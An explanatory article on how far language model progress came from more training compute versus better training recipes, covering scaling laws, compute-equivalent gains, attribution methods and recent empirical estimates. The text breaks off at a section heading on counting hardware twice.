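# Separating the effects of scale from training recipe changes in language model progress

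## Scale, recipe and the problem of dividing the credit

Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, have improved for two broad reasons. Developers have trained them with more computing power and have changed how they train them. Researchers call the amount of computing power scale and everything else about the training the recipe. Scale and recipe have usually changed together, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from each.

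### Pretraining, compute and loss

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. An updating rule called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that a person or an automatic check approves.

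Researchers usually measure pretraining by the model's loss on text held out of training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.53 matches the uncertainty of a choice among twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.25 that of a choice among nine or ten.

The cost of a training run, in arithmetic operations (FLOP), follows from two numbers:

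C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the 6 by counting operations. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) made a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. That paper's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations by the formula.

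Hoffmann and colleagues also trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from training runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still used the formula, fitting it to only the lowest-loss run for each pair of N and D because settings such as the learning rate also affect the loss.

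Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the original fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives the following losses for three hypothetical runs.

| Run | N | D | C | A/N^a | B/D^b | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
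| 16 times the compute, all of it spent on parameters | 16 billion | 20 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 0.136 | 0.356 | 2.309 |
| 16 times the compute, parameters and tokens both raised fourfold | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 2.252 |

The two larger runs use the same amount of compute but end at different losses. Compute alone therefore does not determine the loss, even under a formula that includes only model size and data.

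### What belongs to the recipe

Total compute, 6ND, is scale, but the split between N and D is a choice, so it belongs to the recipe. The recipe also includes the network's architecture, the training objective, the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the tokenizer that splits up the text, and all of post-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts everything except compute as part of the "training algorithm".

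Data is part of both scale and recipe. The number of tokens enters C, but which text developers collect, how they filter and mix it, and whether they add text written by other models are recipe choices. Much of the literature nevertheless counts better data as "algorithmic progress". Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) state in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that their method cannot separate better text from better use of the same text, so their estimate of algorithmic progress covers both. Anson Ho calls the usual term "probably a bit of a misnomer" for this reason in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Beren Millidge makes the same objection in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

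Changing the recipe changes the constants in the loss formula. If it lowers A and B, each term shrinks by a fixed proportion at every size. If it raises a or b, the benefit grows with N and D. New data or a new tokenizer can also change E, and then the losses before and after are no longer comparable because the models are predicting different things.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare a recipe change with extra compute by expressing the change as an amount of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the procedure for techniques applied after pretraining. The procedure is to measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the technique, and then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance. The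 compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, the gain is 5 if a model without the technique would need five times the compute.

Many studies treat this number as a constant. A recipe with a gain of 5 then turns every compute budget C into an "effective compute" of 5C, and successive gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the constant with a function f(C), defined so that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. If f(C) varies with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a claim of a fivefold gain is incomplete unless it specifies the compute at which it holds.

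The invented runs above show how this happens. Suppose the old recipe always uses 20 billion tokens and puts any extra compute into parameters, while the new one keeps 20 tokens for every parameter. At 1.2 × 10^20 operations the two are identical, so the gain is 1. At 1.9 × 10^21 the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.309, which the new recipe reaches with half the compute, so the gain is 2, even though neither recipe changed between the two budgets.

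The size of the gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. The old recipe would need about 4.8 times the compute, not twice, to match the new one's loss of 2.252. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho distinguished the compute that old methods need to catch up from the compute that new methods save when matching the old, and complained that people often conflate the two. They are equal when the gain is constant. In the invented case they can differ without limit because the old recipe, with its data fixed, never gets below a loss of 2.173. If the new recipe goes below that, no amount of compute will let the old one match it.

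The estimated gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, at more than 3,900 on instruction following and at nothing on many other language tasks. Even on a single test, the gain can vary with the score researchers choose. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the compute needed for 60% accuracy had halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% every 0.7 months.

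### Why the historical record cannot divide the credit

Compute and training recipes improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate by comparing the compute, release dates and performance of past models. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year while training compute grew tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase in compute could have added 10 points and better recipes nothing, or the compute could have added 3 points and the recipes 7. Both accounts fit every data point equally well, because the data determine only the sum of the two effects.

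In real records, though, some models in any year used much less compute than others, which helps a statistical fit separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues relied on this variation when they fitted a version of the loss formula to about 230 models, letting the effective size of model and dataset grow by a fixed percentage each year. They still list as a limitation that scaling and better algorithms arrived at the same time.

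Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that the variation among models of the same year can itself be misleading. The yearly trend in the 2024 fit assumes that every laboratory has an equally good recipe in a given year. In practice recipes differ, and a laboratory can test its own in small runs before deciding how much to spend on a large one. If the laboratories with the best recipes also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the recipes' gains to data and understates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with good recipes instead spend less because they are already ahead, the fit overstates it.

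Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and unobserved recipe quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories to differ, so they show that the bias can be large but don't establish its actual size. The exponent b gives a more direct hint. Controlled experiments put it at about 0.37, while the historical fit put it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, that would mean the 2024 study overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the original study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset.

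A partial remedy is to compare models that share a recipe but differ in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with three generations of Llama, whose parameters Meta publishes. They combined many tests into one capability score, then wrote that score as k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b (not the exponent of the loss formula) is the quality of the recipe. Comparing models within one generation gives k. They then attributed to b any improvement among leading models that k and compute did not explain.

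The three generations gave values of k of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the division of credit between scale and recipe depends on which value is used. The compute needed for a given capability fell fivefold a year with the first value, fourfold with the second and twentyfold with the third. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low return to compute. They also had to assume that k is the same for every recipe, because they had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale.

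Whitfill suggested running experiments in which the researcher sets the compute or the algorithm, or finding cases where something unrelated to recipe quality changed a laboratory's compute. Experiments remove the confounding between the two causes, but a second difficulty would remain even with perfect measurements.

### Dividing a gain that needs both factors

Researchers could train four models, one for each combination of an old or new recipe with a small or large amount of compute, and give them the same test.

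| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 40 | 50 |
| New recipe | 48 | 70 |

The score rises by 30 points, from 40 with the old recipe and small compute to 70 with the new recipe and large compute. Counting the compute increase first gives scale 10 points (40 to 50) and the recipe 20 (50 to 70). Counting the recipe change first gives the recipe 8 points (40 to 48) and scale 22 (48 to 70). Scale therefore accounts for a third or nearly three quarters of the gain, depending on which change is counted first.

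Both calculations are correct. Compute alone adds 10 points and the new recipe alone adds 8. The other 12 points of the 30-point gain appear only when the two are combined, so they all count toward whichever factor is added second.

A common solution is the Shapley average, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Scale gets the average of 10 and 22, which is 16, and the recipe gets the average of 20 and 8, which is 14. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used this rule because their fitted formula is not a simple sum of its parts. The shares always add up to the total and no order is favoured, but the rule achieves this by splitting the shared 12 points equally. That split is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that 6 of those points came from compute.

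The split also depends on the units. If the scores 40, 48, 50 and 70 are relabeled 0, 8, 10 and 18, the models keep the same ranking but the shared part disappears, and scale gets 10 points and the recipe 8, whichever is counted first. Similarly, if performance depends only on effective compute and each improvement multiplies effective compute by a constant factor, the logarithms of those factors add and the order doesn't matter. The order matters again if any of those factors varies with scale, or if gains are measured in points on a test where equal multiples of compute don't add equal numbers of points.

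Recipe changes also interact with one another. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from a series of changes separately and multiplied them, which predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Removing one part from a modern recipe can also reduce performance by more than that part originally contributed, because developers have built the other parts to work with it.

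### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about scale often mix up three questions, and the four imaginary models give a different answer to each.

One question is what caused a past gain. For the rise from 40 to 70, the table gives the full answer: 10 points came from compute alone, 8 from the recipe alone and 12 more from combining the two. Any single percentage for scale depends on how one chooses to divide those 12 points between scale and recipe.

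Another question is how much more compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new one, which a compute-equivalent gain measures. Suppose the large budget is a hundred times the small one, and the old recipe would keep gaining 10 points for every further hundredfold increase. It would then reach 70 with 10,000 times the large budget. Someone could truthfully report either that the new recipe was worth a factor of 10,000 in compute or that it contributed 14 of the 30 points. The first figure is so big because the old recipe improves very slowly with compute, and no developer would have paid for the training run it describes.

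What drives the next gain will depend on the return to compute under the present recipe, how much more compute developers can buy, and whether better recipes are there to find. In the example, another hundredfold increase in compute would add 22 points if the new recipe kept gaining at the same rate, which cannot be worked out from the 16-to-14 split alone. Past rates of recipe improvement can be a poor guide because they depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers, the network design behind most current language models, each using a technique that runs only part of the network for each token. The series' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older design, but stays at a factor of two when measured against transformers without the technique.

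## The view that more compute drove most of the progress

Researchers who credit compute with most of the progress claim that a few general methods keep improving as compute grows, and that most gains since the discovery of those methods came from running them at larger scale. The best-known statement of this view is computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation kept getting cheaper, so methods that could use more of it overtook methods that relied on expert knowledge of the problem.

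Most of Sutton's examples come from outside language modelling. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Each of these successes involved a new method as well as more compute, so they are evidence about which recipes benefit from extra compute but don't show how much of the gain came from compute.

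### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

The view rests first on how regularly loss falls with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, and under their law for compute every tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network mattered far less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. Under the same law, though, closing a 3% gap by scaling alone takes about 1.8 times the compute.

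*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a Gwern.net essay about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, makes a broader claim. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict varied data. The essay attributes a weaker form to DeepMind, in which researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, and compute helps them search for each piece and then enlarge it.

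GPT-3 is the essay's main evidence. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier, and its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Its design dated from 2018 and its objective was still to predict the next token, but it could learn new tasks, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. The essay's author had expected returns to weaken by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, but found that "the scaling curves still are not bending". Those curves compare GPT-3 models of different sizes, so they are better evidence for scale than the comparison with GPT-2 alone.

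Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI changed the training text as well as the scale. Ho and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models trained without Wikipedia, and they cite an experiment that shows how much this can matter. In a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text while keeping the total amount of text fixed cut perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell from 2.11 to 1.72 with no extra compute. Part of that fall reflects the closer match between the training text and the test. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that scaling a nearly fixed recipe kept improving the models, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale alone.

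### The historical decomposition by Ho and colleagues

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues is the main attempt to measure the shares over a longer period. They collected language models from 2012 to 2023 with published results on three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. About 231 models had a known test loss, publication date, parameter count and dataset size. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, so that papers with many similar models would not dominate.

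They then added time to the loss formula. In slightly simplified notation, it becomes:

L = A/(N·e^(rt))^a + B/(D·e^(st))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and r and s are the yearly rates at which better recipes raise the effective number of parameters and tokens. A model published a year later behaves as if it had e^r times as many parameters and e^s times as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate r + s, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(r + s) years. A and B differ between test sets. The researchers left out E, the loss that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

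In the preferred fit, a is 0.068 and b is 0.040, and the yearly terms, a times r and b times s, are 0.004 and 0.036. Dividing gives r ≈ 0.06 and s ≈ 0.90, which imply a halving time of about 0.72 years, or a little under nine months. Refitting on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The researchers also tested about 90 versions of the model on held-out data, and the ten best combined gave a similar median of 7.8 months. They report a halving time of roughly eight months as their main result.

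Ho and colleagues compared better recipes with scaling by extrapolating from 2014 to 2023. Over those years, better recipes had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while training compute itself grew by a factor of about a million. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute contributed 6 of the combined 10.3, or 58%.

They also used Shapley values to divide the fall in predicted perplexity between pairs of models into shares due to compute and recipes. By this measure, compute accounted for 60–95% of the gain and recipes for 5–40%.

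| From | To | More parameters | More text | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

The recipe's share is lower in the later comparisons. The researchers favor the explanation that compute spending sped up, since they found no sign that recipe improvement had slowed. Their formula assigns the same recipe quality to every model published on the same date, so the 5% for GPT-2 is what the average yearly trend adds between the two publication dates, not a measurement of what OpenAI changed. The NeurIPS version of the paper gives similar shares, but Ho and colleagues describe them there as only illustrative.

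### How the regression separates compute from time

The fit estimates the effect of scale by comparing models of different sizes published at about the same time, and the effect of recipes by comparing models of similar size published years apart. It works well only with enough data for both comparisons. Results from before 2017 are sparse, and few early researchers could afford to train a large model. Small modern models are a poor substitute for the missing cases. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the earlier study of image classifiers, the researchers noted that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, and that few people work on getting more out of small budgets. They expected this to make compute look more important than it is.

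The two yearly terms are also hard to estimate separately. Neither is statistically significant alone, and when resampling raises one, it tends to lower the other. Their sum was positive in about 95% of the resampled fits. The data therefore provide stronger support for the claim that recipes improved than for any claim about whether models made better use of parameters or of text.

Changes in testing practice add noise to the estimates. Recipe progress lowers perplexity by an estimated 10% or so a year, and a single change in how researchers prepared the WikiText-103 text had about as large an effect. Ho and colleagues reply that changes in testing practice would need to have an effect of that size every year to explain their trend, which they consider implausible.

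The formula also assumes that a recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but versions whose exponents change over time predicted held-out results almost as well. The data therefore cannot rule out what Gundlach and colleagues later argued, that much of the measured recipe gain appears only at large scale.

Ho and colleagues report much more uncertainty in the published version than in the first, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time, although they are sceptical of the fastest values. The division of credit between compute and recipe changes greatly across this range. The following table keeps the millionfold growth in compute and varies only the rate of recipe progress over the nine years.

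| Assumed recipe progress | Total recipe gain | Compute's share, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2 months | 2 × 10^16 | 27% |
| Halving every 4.5 months | 17 million | 45% |
| Central extrapolation | 22,000 | 58% |
| Halving every 14.3 months | 190 | 73% |
| Halving every 22 months | 30 | 80% |
| One-ninth of the central rate | 3 | 93% |

Compute has the larger share at the central estimate, but both intervals include rates at which recipes do.

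### Whitfill's correction and the reply

Whitfill objects that scale and recipe quality may be correlated among models of the same year, and the last row of the table shows how this would affect the result. If laboratories with better recipes use less data, models trained on small datasets will perform surprisingly well, and the regression will underestimate the effect of data, making the exponent b too low. The rate of progress in data efficiency is the yearly term divided by b, so the estimated rate will be too high.

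Taken at face value, the gap between the fitted and experimental values of b suggests that the estimated rate of recipe progress is nine times too high. If the whole rate were overstated by that much, the gain of 22,000 would shrink to about 3, the halving time would lengthen to roughly six years, and compute's share would rise to 93%. Even this correction might be too small, because in Whitfill's equations the same selection that lowers b also raises the yearly term. Selection strong enough to explain the whole gap in exponents would therefore overstate the rate more than ninefold.

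However, much of the gap could come from the difference in formulas. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss above E. Under the experimental formula, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens instead of 20 billion shrinks the data term by 57% but the total loss by only 8%. The historical formula has no E, so its two terms make up the entire loss, and their exponents must be small to match such a slow decline. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding E hardly changed their exponents. But that fit put E close to zero, which left the formula nearly unchanged. If leaving out E shrinks the yearly term along with the exponent, the ratio between them could be roughly right even though the exponent is far too low.

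The bias could also have led to an understatement, and Whitfill's only evidence for an overstatement is the gap in exponents. A compute share of 93% after the correction is therefore possible but not established.

Anson Ho replied in Epoch AI's newsletter, accepting that the study had wrongly assumed equal recipe quality across laboratories and calling the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but it did not change the numbers much. With updated data, the central estimate of recipe progress is still threefold a year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

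Ho still believes that recipes improve quickly, because different approaches all give fast rates, although Ho grants that they share most of their weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is that recipes improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In the 2024 study, compute doubled every six months, or grew fourfold a year. At those rates, compute would account for only about 38% of total progress, so Ho, who led the main study behind this view, now has a best guess that favors recipes over compute.

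### Evidence from 2022 to 2025

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides more recent support, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. It expresses scores as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds.

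Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After correction for guessing, the score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for 2.9 in the regression, more than the whole gain. Recipe improvements common to the field added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because Llama 2 70B scored just under 0.9 above the level predicted from its compute, date and developer, while GPT-4.5 scored just under 0.5 below its predicted level. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

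GPT-4.5's shortfall may mean that the regression overestimates the effect of compute for the largest models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47. At that rate, the 5,000-fold growth would account for about 1.7, or roughly two-thirds of the gain. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, although compute remained the main factor when the researchers dropped models whose figures came from that source. They excluded ten reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

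The regression gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, which answers part of Whitfill's objection by controlling for lasting differences between companies, but it cannot control for differences between recipes within a company. These differences are large. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date.

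The result is also limited to frontier models. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50.

### Necessary cause or larger cause

The evidence that compute was necessary is stronger than the evidence that it was the larger cause. Ho and colleagues found no case in their data where better recipes had cut the required compute by even a factor of 10,000. They also saw no compelling evidence that a very small model could match a very large one by using all modern techniques together. Nobody has shown how to reach frontier performance with 2014 levels of compute.

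Scaling also depended on training recipes, however. Beren Millidge argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that scaling became possible only after researchers had solved a series of training problems. Many optimizers, including simple gradient descent with momentum, did not work at scale, and Millidge dates the ability to scale to the arrival of the Adam optimizer. Large runs also needed careful learning rate and batch size schedules, and systems that could spread training over many machines and catch instabilities. Smooth scaling curves come from models for which researchers had already solved these problems, so attributing the gains to compute alone overlooks the contribution of those solutions.

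The transformer raises the same problem for the historical shares. Ho and colleagues estimated that it was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all recipe gains over nine years. They said the estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it practical to use much more compute, because their method would then count some of its benefit as scaling.

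How much the transformer mattered depends on what older designs could have done with the same resources. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, but with more compute, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. If so, the transformer reduced the compute needed for progress, and compute was the main cause of what followed. If recurrent networks would instead have stopped improving, the later growth in compute would have achieved little without the transformer.

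## The view that better recipes drove most of the progress

Researchers who credit recipes with most of the progress point to models that match their predecessors with a fraction of the training compute. They accept that larger runs produce better models, but argue that better recipes have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance so quickly that they have contributed more than extra compute. In the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, training compute grew about fourfold a year, so recipes would be the larger factor, measured in orders of magnitude, if they cut the compute needed by more than a factor of four each year. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

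### Compute multipliers

In the earlier *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a curve that relates spending on training to performance, and calls an improvement that shifts the curve a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

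A team that Amodei led estimated in 2020 that such improvements were worth a factor of 1.68 a year. Amodei's guess for 2025 was about 4. Two medium multipliers or eight small ones a year would reach that if their gains multiply in full. The essay does not derive the figure, but it gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. Anthropic released that model 15 months after GPT-4, and it beat GPT-4 on almost all tests at about a tenth of the price. But prices also depend on hardware, profit margins and the cost of running the model, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

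Amodei applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million to train. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as the leading American ones would be three to four times cheaper to train about a year later. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than those models by a further factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's saving would be no larger than the trend predicts.

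In this account, companies respond to a better recipe by spending more on training, because the same money now buys a more capable model. Better recipes would then have caused some of the growth in training compute, and a calculation that changes one factor while holding the other fixed would leave out this effect.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Checking a yearly rate like Amodei's requires a measure of performance that stays useful for several years, and most tests don't. Weak models all score near 0% on a new test, and within a year or two strong models all score near 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues joined many tests into one scale with this formula:

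score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The models do not all need to take the same tests. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test make it possible to put all three tests on the same scale.

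The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, leaving out any model with three or fewer scores. Because only differences between C and D matter, they fixed the scale by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It currently gives a range of plausible values for each model and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of the index's tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so equal gains in percentage points can reflect very different gains in capability.

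The index uses neither training compute nor release date, so it does not favor scale or recipes in advance. It relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, but in the original study, some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on a test of identifying places in images.

### From capability scores to a sixfold gain

Ho and colleagues then averaged k, the return to compute in their equation C = k log F + b, over the three generations of Llama and got 0.168. With natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting that improvement from compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the researchers concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

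Capability among leading models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so recipes would account for about 54% of the rise and compute for the rest. The recipe share is 47% if k comes from Llama 2 alone and 73% if it comes from Llama 3.1 alone. These shares are approximate because the two trends come from slightly different sets of models. Still, even a sixfold yearly gain from recipes amounts to only about half of the progress when compute is also growing several-fold a year.

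The estimate varies widely with the method.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama, models with the highest capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from Llama, models with the best recipes for their date | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models with known compute, highest capability | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10× | 2–400× |

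Estimating k from all models probably gives too low a rate. Later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the fit attributes some of the recipes' gains to compute. The regression on compute and date also has trouble separating their effects, because compute rose over time. The direct comparison avoids a formula but uses only six to twelve models at each level of capability.

Another possible problem is that developers train models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from tests whose results laboratories publish with scores from tests whose results they don't publish. The first group of scores was 0.12 higher on average, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

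Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised broader doubts in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Across the available studies, estimates of recipe progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho found that hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not that different. Better data could explain part of the million-fold gain. Recipe changes whose benefit grows with compute could also explain part of it, but some of that part would then be due to scaling.

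### Catching up with a known level

The estimates of fastest progress come from measuring how soon someone can match an existing model with less training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, does this for 2023 to 2025. Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a series of scores, Scher took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through their compute and release dates.

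The median line showed compute falling 16-fold a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was almost 60-fold. Individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, but Scher gave no weight to the slowest lines, which came from scores that only two or three models had reached at record efficiency. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

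One critic objected that two inefficient reference models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. Many researchers believe the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for weak recipes. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next model to reach it will seem to show rapid progress even if its developer has discovered nothing new. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute.

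Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from almost 60-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still considered the method unreliable because the lines differ so much. Even so, the critic predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for the following year, so the two disagreed more about how much the calculation adds than about whether catching up is fast.

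Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate how such a rate can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But Scher compared the newer model in its reasoning mode, in which it writes many more tokens before answering, and it cost more to run on the tests than the older one. Before post-training, the two models were about equal. The newer model did save training compute, but some of its advantage in scores came from using extra compute when answering.

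Matching a known level is also easier than advancing the frontier. Later developers know that the level is attainable, can often read how others reached it, and can train on text from the models that reached it first. A 16-fold catch-up rate therefore does not imply that a frontier company could gain as much from a year of work with fixed compute as from using 16 times the compute. Scher draws the same distinction and says the estimate applies only to catching up.

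The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, shows how much of a fast rate of progress can come from known techniques. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the training time on the same eight chips from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, sorted the 77 records by the origin of each idea. Contributors gained a factor of 6.7 from techniques they took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from ideas they adapted and 1.6 from ideas they invented. The invented ideas included the Muon optimizer, which developers later used in much larger models, so the contest also advanced the frontier.

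### Counting hardware twice

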